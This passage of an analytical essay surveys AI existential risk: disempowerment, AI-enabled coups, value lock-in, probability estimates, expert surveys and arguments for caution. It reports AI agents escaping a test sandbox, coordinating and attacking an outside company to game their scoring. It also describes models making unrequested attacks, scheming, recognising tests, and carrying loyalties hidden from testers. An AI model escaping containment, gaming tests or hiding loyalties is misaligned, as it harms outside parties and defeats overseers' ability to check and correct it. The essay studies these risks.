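He also doubts the suggestion by Kulveit and colleagues that the process might be "global and permanent". The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both the technology and public debate. Different institutions should lead to different outcomes, and a country that had kept people in charge could be an example to the rest.

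Jedlička is right that a quiet slide into irrelevance is improbable. But his examples are better evidence that people would fight than that they would win. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a brief effect, and the Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios still needed them. Differences between countries would help only while the more cautious ones could defend themselves and stay solvent. Resistance therefore matters most if it comes early, though it could backfire by giving a frightened government a reason to automate its police. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to contain a revolt.

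### Seizure of power by a small group

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone intending it, but *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about people who deliberately take control of a country with AI systems that obey them. It starts from the fact that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed help from many people, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the government running. Hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 failed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a few leaders may be able to seize power without anyone else's consent.

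The researchers identify three conditions that would make this possible. AI systems might be openly loyal to the head of an institution, so that a president or chief executive could replace people who might refuse illegal orders with systems that would obey. AI systems might secretly serve one person while appearing to serve everybody. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at things such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers.

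A coup through secret loyalties could begin years before anyone noticed it. A senior figure at an AI company could train a model to favour him and to hide this from testers. If the company used that model to develop its next one, the model could pass the loyalty on. Governments and armies might then buy the later models because they were the best available, and use them to run more and more of their equipment. When he chose to act, the military systems would obey him, and he would not need anyone else to join the conspiracy.

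Taking over a government wouldn't by itself be an existential catastrophe, since dictatorships fall. But a dictatorship backed by AI might be harder to bring down. Dictators usually worry about rivals in their own army and security services, and AI systems could replace both. They could also watch the whole population and keep the regime's policies in place after the dictator's death. Other countries would remain, though, so the loss would be permanent for humanity as a whole only if the group dominated the world, or if a few such regimes divided it between them and avoided destroying each other.

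Preventing an AI-assisted coup is much easier than reversing one. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outside experts check them for hidden loyalties, and stop any single person from secretly changing how they behave. Several independent bodies, including courts and legislatures, could have access to the strongest systems so that no group has a decisive lead. Military AI could be required to disobey illegal orders, as soldiers are. After a successful coup, the remaining hopes would be foreign pressure, a split within the ruling group, or a failure of the AI systems.

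The argument assumes AI reliable enough to trust with a coup, which is open to doubt. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* wrote that if AI systems seized a country on someone's orders and then handed that person power, this would suggest alignment was working. The same commenter thought that a human attempt would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it, so the AI might end up in power instead of them. This gives ambitious people a selfish reason to hesitate, although many past coup leaders have overestimated their control over their allies.

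One common proposal for preventing AI takeover is to restrict the most dangerous models to very few people. This makes theft and careless use less likely, but it also gives those people the exclusive access that a coup would require. Outside checks on them reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

### Lock-in of mistaken values

A society could also lose its future by getting what it asked for. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed the best possible but was dismal. Many past societies were confident that slavery was acceptable. They or their successors changed their minds because nothing could hold their values fixed.

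Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove this safety valve. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less all the intellectual work people can. The three describe how an institution that ran on such systems could keep the same goals for an extremely long time:

1. Its founders record their values in detail. A written constitution leaves much to interpretation, but a stored AI system that understands the values can answer questions about cases the founders never considered.
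2. The institution keeps many copies of this record in different places and regularly corrects any that differ.
3. AI systems with those values do the institution's work. They don't age or die, and the institution can compare them with the stored originals and restart any that have drifted.
4. The institution has enough power to prevent rebellion and defeat outside attackers, and enough spare capacity to survive natural disasters.

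The second step works well. Suppose that each copy of a piece of information has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, an error gets through only if at least two copies are corrupted between the same checks, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. Adding copies lowers that chance further. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so a fault that affected every copy at once could defeat the system.

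Human regimes end because leaders die, heirs disagree with them, officials become corrupt and each generation has to learn the regime's beliefs again. AI could in principle remove all of these causes. The three researchers conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution, it could pursue its goals for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is technically feasible and don't predict that anyone will do it.

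Their argument also assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they choose. The danger of locking in human values therefore grows as alignment improves. If alignment fails, an AI could use the same methods to preserve its unintended goals.

Once such an institution existed, it could be reformed only through its own rules. The founders could include a procedure for changing their minds, or make only a few protections permanent, such as a right to dissent. They could also leave several independent powers in place so that no single set of values controls everything. Lock-in can even be useful if it permanently protects the freedom to keep arguing. But people who are sure of their values are the least likely to include a way out, and the institution might treat any later doubts as a fault to correct.

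The claim is hard to test, because nobody has observed anything comparable. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in a weak point of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* (Cold Takes). He described his earlier treatment as hand-wavy and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap on storage and copying, but is less convincing on politics. An institution that copies a goal perfectly could still apply it differently after its circumstances have changed beyond recognition, and the figures of millions or trillions of years assume that nobody has overlooked a way for the institution to fail. Still, a regime wouldn't need to last that long to be far more durable than any in history.

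### Who decides that a civilisation has failed?

Calling a surviving civilisation a catastrophe requires some view of what it should have been. Cremer and Kemp argue that the usual definitions rest on an unusual, unstated view, which the two call the techno-utopian approach. It has three parts. Transhumanism values moving beyond ordinary human biology. Total utilitarianism seeks the greatest possible sum of well-being, wherever and whenever it occurs. Strong longtermism gives overwhelming importance to effects on the distant future.

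Cremer and Kemp's best example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Bostrom's definition of existential risk counts this as permanent stagnation and puts it in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, though many people would call it a success. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They say the choice of definition also affects policy. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in overcoming biology will see slower technological progress as a risk, while others will see faster progress as one.

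Ord's definition avoids mentioning technological maturity, but Cremer and Kemp think this only hides the problem. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to our potential before deciding what it consists of. They also ask how much of it must be lost, and how permanently, before the loss counts as "existential". They would study extinction and global catastrophes separately from the ethical question of which futures are good.

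Bostrom answered part of this criticism in advance. He acknowledges that flawed realization is partly a matter of values and people will disagree about some cases. But people don't have to be utilitarians to care about an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams sees humanity's future as a shared project that includes justice, knowledge and art, and such a catastrophe would end or stunt it. We may also owe it to our ancestors to pass on what they left us. Bostrom's most useful reply is that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should preserve our ability to learn more and change course. This gives us reason to avoid irreversible outcomes even if nobody knows which future is best.

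He also says that it isn't true by definition that every existential catastrophe is bad overall. Cremer and Kemp therefore go a little too far in suggesting that his definition makes the peaceful low-technology society morally equivalent to nuclear extinction. Their reading is partly understandable, because he also writes that stagnation and extinction are comparably serious.

Keeping options open still requires judgement, since some choices preserve one good option by closing another. But Cremer and Kemp grant that there are futures almost nobody would want to live in. A worldwide tyranny that no one can remove is surely one of them, and so is a world in which people can't feed themselves because no institution needs them. Their criticism is much stronger against counting peaceful stagnation as a catastrophe. It also leaves it unclear whether relative disempowerment should count. If people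 were rich, safe and powerless, some would think humanity had lost what mattered most, and others would be content. In cases like that, an estimate of existential risk partly reflects how bad the person making it thinks the outcome would be.

### Can permanent abstention be a catastrophe?

On Bostrom's definition, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe by being too careful. If it never reaches technological maturity, it has stagnated, however comfortable life may be. Bostrom thinks a mature civilisation would probably be able to create superintelligent minds. Permanently refusing to build them would therefore probably count as an existential catastrophe, at least if it kept humanity far below what it could otherwise achieve. This conclusion depends on the definition, so people who share Cremer and Kemp's doubts about technological maturity can reject it.

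A temporary delay is different from a permanent loss. Bostrom argues that getting the setup right matters much more than how soon humanity makes good use of the universe's resources, and he calls a delay of even several million years "brief". He adds that the shortest path to mature technology may not be the best one. This reasoning gives almost no weight to people who would die during the delay, but their deaths matter far more on a person-affecting view.

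An ordinary ban probably wouldn't last forever, because governments change policy, treaties collapse and people cheat. Making it permanent would require the kind of enforcement that makes a lasting tyranny possible. Cremer and Kemp raise a similar worry about another of Bostrom's ideas, surveillance and policing extensive enough to stop anyone from using a catastrophic technology, because an authoritarian state could take over the system. A ban on superintelligence would itself pose the most existential risk if it depended on powers that nobody could later take away.

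## How likely is such a catastrophe, and what do present AI systems show?

Estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe run from well under 1% to above 90%. They differ partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they are answering different questions. Some give the chance that everyone dies within ten years, while others give the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at any time. Every estimate is a judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

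### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the question into six steps. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Each percentage below is his probability that a step comes true by 2070 if all the earlier ones do.

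1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
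6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six steps. In a May 2022 note, he put his total above 10% but left the individual figures unchanged.

He doubted the third and fifth steps most. On the third, he thought that strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems. But he also expected developers to choose among systems whose objectives they neither understood nor directly controlled. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control.

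The total depends heavily on those two steps. It rises to about 21% if both are 80% instead of 40%, and falls to about 1.3% if both are 20%. Two people could therefore agree on the other four steps and still reach totals that differ by a factor of sixteen. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

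The first two steps are about whether anyone builds the systems, and together they halve the final probability. Someone who is now sure that people will build them, and who keeps Carlsmith's other four figures, gets about 10%. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% would therefore have been higher if he had expected the technology sooner.

### Do many steps make the answer too low?

One objection to this method is that it invites what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so splitting a claim into more steps lowers the overall estimate. Someone who never goes above 80% for a step will reach at most 51% with three steps, 26% with six and 11% with ten for the same claim.

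People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By the time AI systems had done $1 trillion of damage, governments and companies would presumably have ignored or mishandled a series of warnings. That would be a reason to expect them to fail again, so the fifth step should have a higher probability than it seems to deserve today. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, so the product is a lower bound.

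Carlsmith raises all three problems himself. To check the first, he rewrote the argument with three steps, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also points out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. The objection is a good reason to distrust a low product, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. Someone could also make survival look unlikely by listing ten things that must go right for humanity to survive.

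Carlsmith also worried about bias. He discussed the subject mostly with people who were already concerned about it, and he expected this to affect his judgement in ways he couldn't fully correct.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The main question, which sets no deadline, is how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version in the 2023 round, with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

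AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, before any of the incidents of 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median doubled from 5%, but the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median that far.

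The researchers disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of them put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to defer to.

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people invited by mistake. Frontier AI companies publish less than they used to, so their staff are probably under-represented. People who care about the subject may also have been more willing to reply.

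Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would surpass people. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that the survey's critics underestimate how robust it is because they misunderstand its method.

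Forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In the latest round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098, 56 years later, although the two events are nearly the same. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, found a more extreme difference in 2023 when it asked about human extinction by 2100 in two ways. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, while those who answered with odds of "1 in X" gave a figure about 750,000 times smaller.

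Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a 2026 summit on existential security, 59 attendees, most of them prominent in AI safety, gave a median estimate of 25%. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of around 50% beforehand, though the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control was before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one Swedish university gave 60–80%. Others considered the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and still others said nobody knew enough to estimate the chance.

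A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about another problem, such as misinformation. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question.

Repeating these figures doesn't make them better supported. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' typical answer was close to the researchers' median, but Kauk warns that they are probably repeating published polls from their training data.

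### What forecasters answer

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, tend to give much lower figures. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and subject experts argued with each other for months. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the superforecasters' estimates as 0.38% for AI causing human extinction by the end of the century and 2.1% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. The AI experts in the tournament gave about 3% for extinction, and the debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

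One explanation is that superforecasters are good at resisting dramatic stories. Another is that their skill comes from questions about elections, wars and prices, where the past is a reasonable guide. Nobody has shown that the skill carries over to an event with no precedent.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the first, progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the second, AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

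| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This comparison is more informative than a single number because the same people judged both scenarios. Any bias they have probably affects both estimates, so the ratio may be more trustworthy than either figure. Optimists and pessimists on the panel also agreed on a reason: faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

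But the fivefold difference by 2100 doesn't show how much a policy of slowing down would help. AI might progress slowly because it is hard to improve, and that world would differ in many other ways from one where companies could go fast but chose not to. The question also excludes a loss of control without deaths and includes disasters that humanity would survive.

Estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower, and headlines about experts predicting an AI catastrophe may refer to any of these thresholds. The Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts saw a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 for 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they considered. Such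 outcomes included a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion.

### Geoffrey Irving, Evan Hubinger and others

Some of the most quoted estimates of 2026 came from people who had worked at leading AI companies. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the alignment of its models, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade" (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). He also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

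Newspapers soon combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's earlier date. The Irish Times wrote of a more than 10% chance of extinction by 2030, and the summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", though the article itself has Hubinger's actual wording. Coxon had given no probability, and Hubinger's was for a later date.

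Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies as a result of superintelligence at about 50%. He attributes this mainly to what people do in the next few years to a decade, though the deaths themselves might come later. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, which relays an interview from the British press, also reports that after years of thought he could narrow the risk only to between 10% and 90%, and decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. The 50% therefore reflects how little he thinks anyone knows rather than a precise calculation.

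Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says the chance of such a catastrophe is at least 10%, a level he considers absurdly high. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the series, acknowledges that it found its speakers through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, avoided giving a number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as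 seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

These people have seen more of the newest systems than most academics, which is a reason to listen to them. But they have also chosen careers that make sense only if the danger is real, and they talk to each other, so five of them saying "10%" is much weaker evidence than five independent estimates.

### The Hugging Face incident

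In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when some of them escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Smartmania, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them so that they could game it.

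The staff running the test didn't know this was happening. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg analysis, adds that the investigators found gaps in OpenAI's test procedures and that other developers soon disclosed similar cases. Anadolu Agency reported in July that models from one of these developers, Anthropic, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A new international scientific panel on AI devoted its first brief to the July incident, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) stresses that no human had directed the individual steps.

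The incident is good evidence for some parts of the case for existential risk. The agents were misaligned and coordinated on a large scale, and they harmed an outside company before any public release. The incident also suggests that developers may not notice trouble as soon as it begins.

It is poor evidence for the later parts. A test score is a narrow goal, and nothing in the findings suggests that the agents wanted lasting power or tried to disempower anyone. The damage was far less than Carlsmith's $1 trillion. OpenAI regained control and paused some of its training, so people could still correct the failure.

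A sceptic can go further and point out that faulty containment explains a good deal of what happened. OpenAI had told its agents to break into computers and had put them in an environment that leaked, and the misconfigured tests at Anthropic fit the same pattern. Perhaps the lesson is to build better test environments. But developers of a dangerous system would have to rely on the same kind of containment, and one of the world's best-funded AI companies got it wrong with a system it knew was good at hacking. Carlsmith expected "warning shots" of this sort before anything much worse, and his optimism depended partly on people responding to them.

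### Tests and test recognition

Researchers can look for the same behaviour in simulations without endangering anyone. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

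The increase is worrying, but the figures count completed attacks, so they don't show whether Astra is more inclined to exceed its instructions or equally inclined and better at completing attacks. Either way, a tendency that did little harm in a weaker model may do more in a stronger one.

Developers can also reduce bad behaviour once they know about it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about rules against deception before it acted. Its rate of secretly breaking rules or hiding information fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. If developers could do this for every failure they found, testing and repair might keep up with the danger.

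Some of the improvement may have come from the models suspecting that they were being tested. In the same study, they often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers showed that believing this made them behave better. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability directly by giving models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and asking which were which. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

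*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists *situational awareness* as one of the preconditions in its version of Carlsmith's argument. A model has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI system and whether it is in training or in use. This knowledge doesn't make a model hostile, and a harmless model could also recognise a test. But it makes a good test result less informative, especially for the systems people most need to understand.

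### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-developed alternative view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. After a method is invented, companies must build useful products from it, and other organisations must rearrange their work around those products. That last stage usually takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are strict.

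The two also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do only what its position in the world allows, and people can limit its access, monitor it, audit it and keep the means to shut it off. They think an AI would have to prove reliable in many minor roles before anyone gave it an important one, and that a system foolish enough to turn the world into paperclips would fail long before then. In The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly says that such a machine would face planning permission requirements, lawsuits and public anger. He thinks AI is more likely to help people ruin their own societies.

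Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about hospitals, banks and government offices, which adopt technology slowly. Their view fits AI companies less well, because those companies immediately use their newest models in their own research. The July incident involved neither a slow customer nor a cautious regulator. Much also depends on whether a capable system would behave the same way in an important role as it had in minor ones. Models' ability to recognize when they are being tested makes that uncertain.

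### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether AI systems that improve themselves would set off runaway growth. He argues that improvements get harder to find, noting that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even if AI made most parts of research very fast, the slowest remaining part, such as physical experiments or building chip factories, would limit overall progress. He also observes that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance.

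Some evidence does suggest that AI can help speed up AI research. Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives reasons to think this estimate is too high. In a comparison of decisions about how to proceed with AI research, the same model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 had only matched them. Some experimental systems can also rewrite their own code in ways that make them better at rewriting it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes several, but cautions that such results don't by themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration.

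Academics and AI company staff read this evidence differently. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company staff. The staff know more about what the systems can do, but also have more reason to believe in their own products.

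If Thorstad is right, people will probably have more time to notice and fix problems, which lowers the risk considerably but doesn't remove it. Carlsmith deliberately avoided relying on very rapid escalation, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. An AI catastrophe has no past record or agreed theory to draw on, so the estimates are personal opinions expressed as percentages. They add that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based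 on an opinion that reasonable people can reject.

Finding out which forecasters are right is also nearly impossible. If one forecaster gives a 0.4% chance of catastrophe this century and another gives 10%, they give a safe century probabilities of 99.6% and 90%. A safe century would therefore favour the first forecaster by only about 1.1 to 1, after a wait of more than seventy years. If the catastrophe does happen, nobody may be left to compare the forecasts.

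The philosopher Carissa Véliz reaches a similar conclusion in The Irish Times. She says forecasts vary widely because "we are clueless" and because people's wishes influence what they predict. Yet she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgement about how likely the catastrophe is. Carlsmith responds to this kind of scepticism about forecasting by arguing that our actions often express bets about the future even if we refuse to state the odds. For example, a government that does nothing because the probability is unknown is acting as if it were low.

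Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we shouldn't rely heavily on the figures. A calculation whose result changes between 3% and 8% shouldn't decide anything, because no method of estimation can tell those two apart. But some decisions don't need such precision. A commenter on Hanania's article thought that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies, since either is far too high. That is plausible for cheap measures such as better testing, but less so for a long and costly halt.

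Low forecasts also need careful handling because, as another commenter on the same article noted, some optimists may expect governments to step in. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A forecast that is low partly because the forecaster expects regulation would understate the risk without it, so it may be a poor argument against regulating.

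The numbers support the claim that many well-informed people consider the danger far from negligible. They can also show where two people disagree, as Carlsmith's steps do, and whether a group's opinion has changed over time. But they don't measure how dangerous AI is or show that experts agree on slowing down. Portfolio reports that in the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said faster development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose slower development and 29% chose the current pace.

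The case for slower development depends on how much of the risk a slowdown would remove, so even an accurate estimate of the total risk would not settle it. A delay that prevents a tenth of a 10% risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, as does a delay that prevents half of a 2% risk. None of these surveys included a question about how much a deliberate delay would help.

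## Why would a risk that cannot be undone favour caution over speed?

Four arguments support being more careful about a catastrophe that nobody can undo than about an equally likely one that people could repair. The loss would be enormous, waiting keeps options open while people learn more, and nobody can learn from a fatal mistake. People may also have a duty not to gamble with humanity's existence when they don't know the odds. These arguments rest on different premises, so someone can reject one and still accept another.

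### The size of the loss

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so a war that killed everyone might prevent nearly all of civilisation's history from happening.

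Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be ten million billion future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average. He gets far larger figures when he includes settlements in space and minds that run on computers.

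In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom used the same reasoning to compare safety with speed. Each year of delay before humanity spreads into space loses a vast number of possible lives, because stars are burning energy that future people could have used. But a year is a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, and an existential catastrophe would destroy that whole future. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, since 1% of a billion years is ten million years.

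This argument makes three strong assumptions: that possible future lives count as much as present ones (the impersonal view), that their value adds up, and that the future will be long and good if humanity gets through the present danger. Someone who holds a person-affecting view will reject the ten-million-year delay, because everyone now alive would die during it.

Bostrom turned the argument into a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, the rule of maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It differs from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. If fast development gives a 90% chance of an OK outcome and slow development gives 95%, maxipok favours the slow option. The difference in probability doesn't matter under maximin, because extinction is the worst case either way. Bostrom points out that maximin would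 instead favour whichever option makes life more pleasant before extinction.

Maxipok also has a weakness, since it treats all OK outcomes alike. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of a future worth 80 on some scale, and another gives a 92% chance of a future worth 50. The first has an expected value of 72 and the second 46, but maxipok favours the second. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that the rule makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. They think people can also improve the long-term future in other ways, such as by influencing which values and institutions become permanent.

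A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* replied that this objection works against maxipok as a strict principle but not as a rough guide, and Bostrom offers it only as a rough guide. The objection still matters for the pace of AI, because a slowdown that put all advanced AI in the hands of a few officials might raise the chance of survival but make the surviving world much worse.

### Tiny probabilities

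Always letting the largest stakes decide leads to absurd conclusions. A stranger might promise to save a trillion trillion lives by magic in return for your wallet. You would surely put the chance that this is true at far less than one in a trillion, but multiplying even that chance by the number of lives gives a huge expected benefit, which implies that you should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call a way of making decisions *fanatical* if tiny probabilities of vast value can override everything else.

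Many researchers put the danger from AI at several per cent, which makes it unlike the stranger's promise. People take precautions against much smaller chances of dying, for example by wearing seat belts, without any calculation about the next billion years. But a decision should be judged by how much it changes the risk, and that change may be tiny even if the risk is large. One person who writes to a politician about AI might lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, or raise it by the same amount by provoking a backlash. With stakes as large as Bostrom's, either effect would outweigh anything else that person could do in the same time. The argument from size is more useful for major policies, where evidence can at least show whether they make people safer.

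### Thorstad's objection

Another objection is that, even if Bostrom's ethics are right, preventing extinction this century may gain humanity only a short future if every later century is just as dangerous. Thorstad (2023) makes this argument in *High Risk, Low Reward*, using a model he credits to Ord.

Suppose that each century of human existence has value v and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. A century's value counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is

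v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk per century is 20%, but nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it secures this century's value and the chance of everything after it, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is therefore

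fr × v/r = fv.

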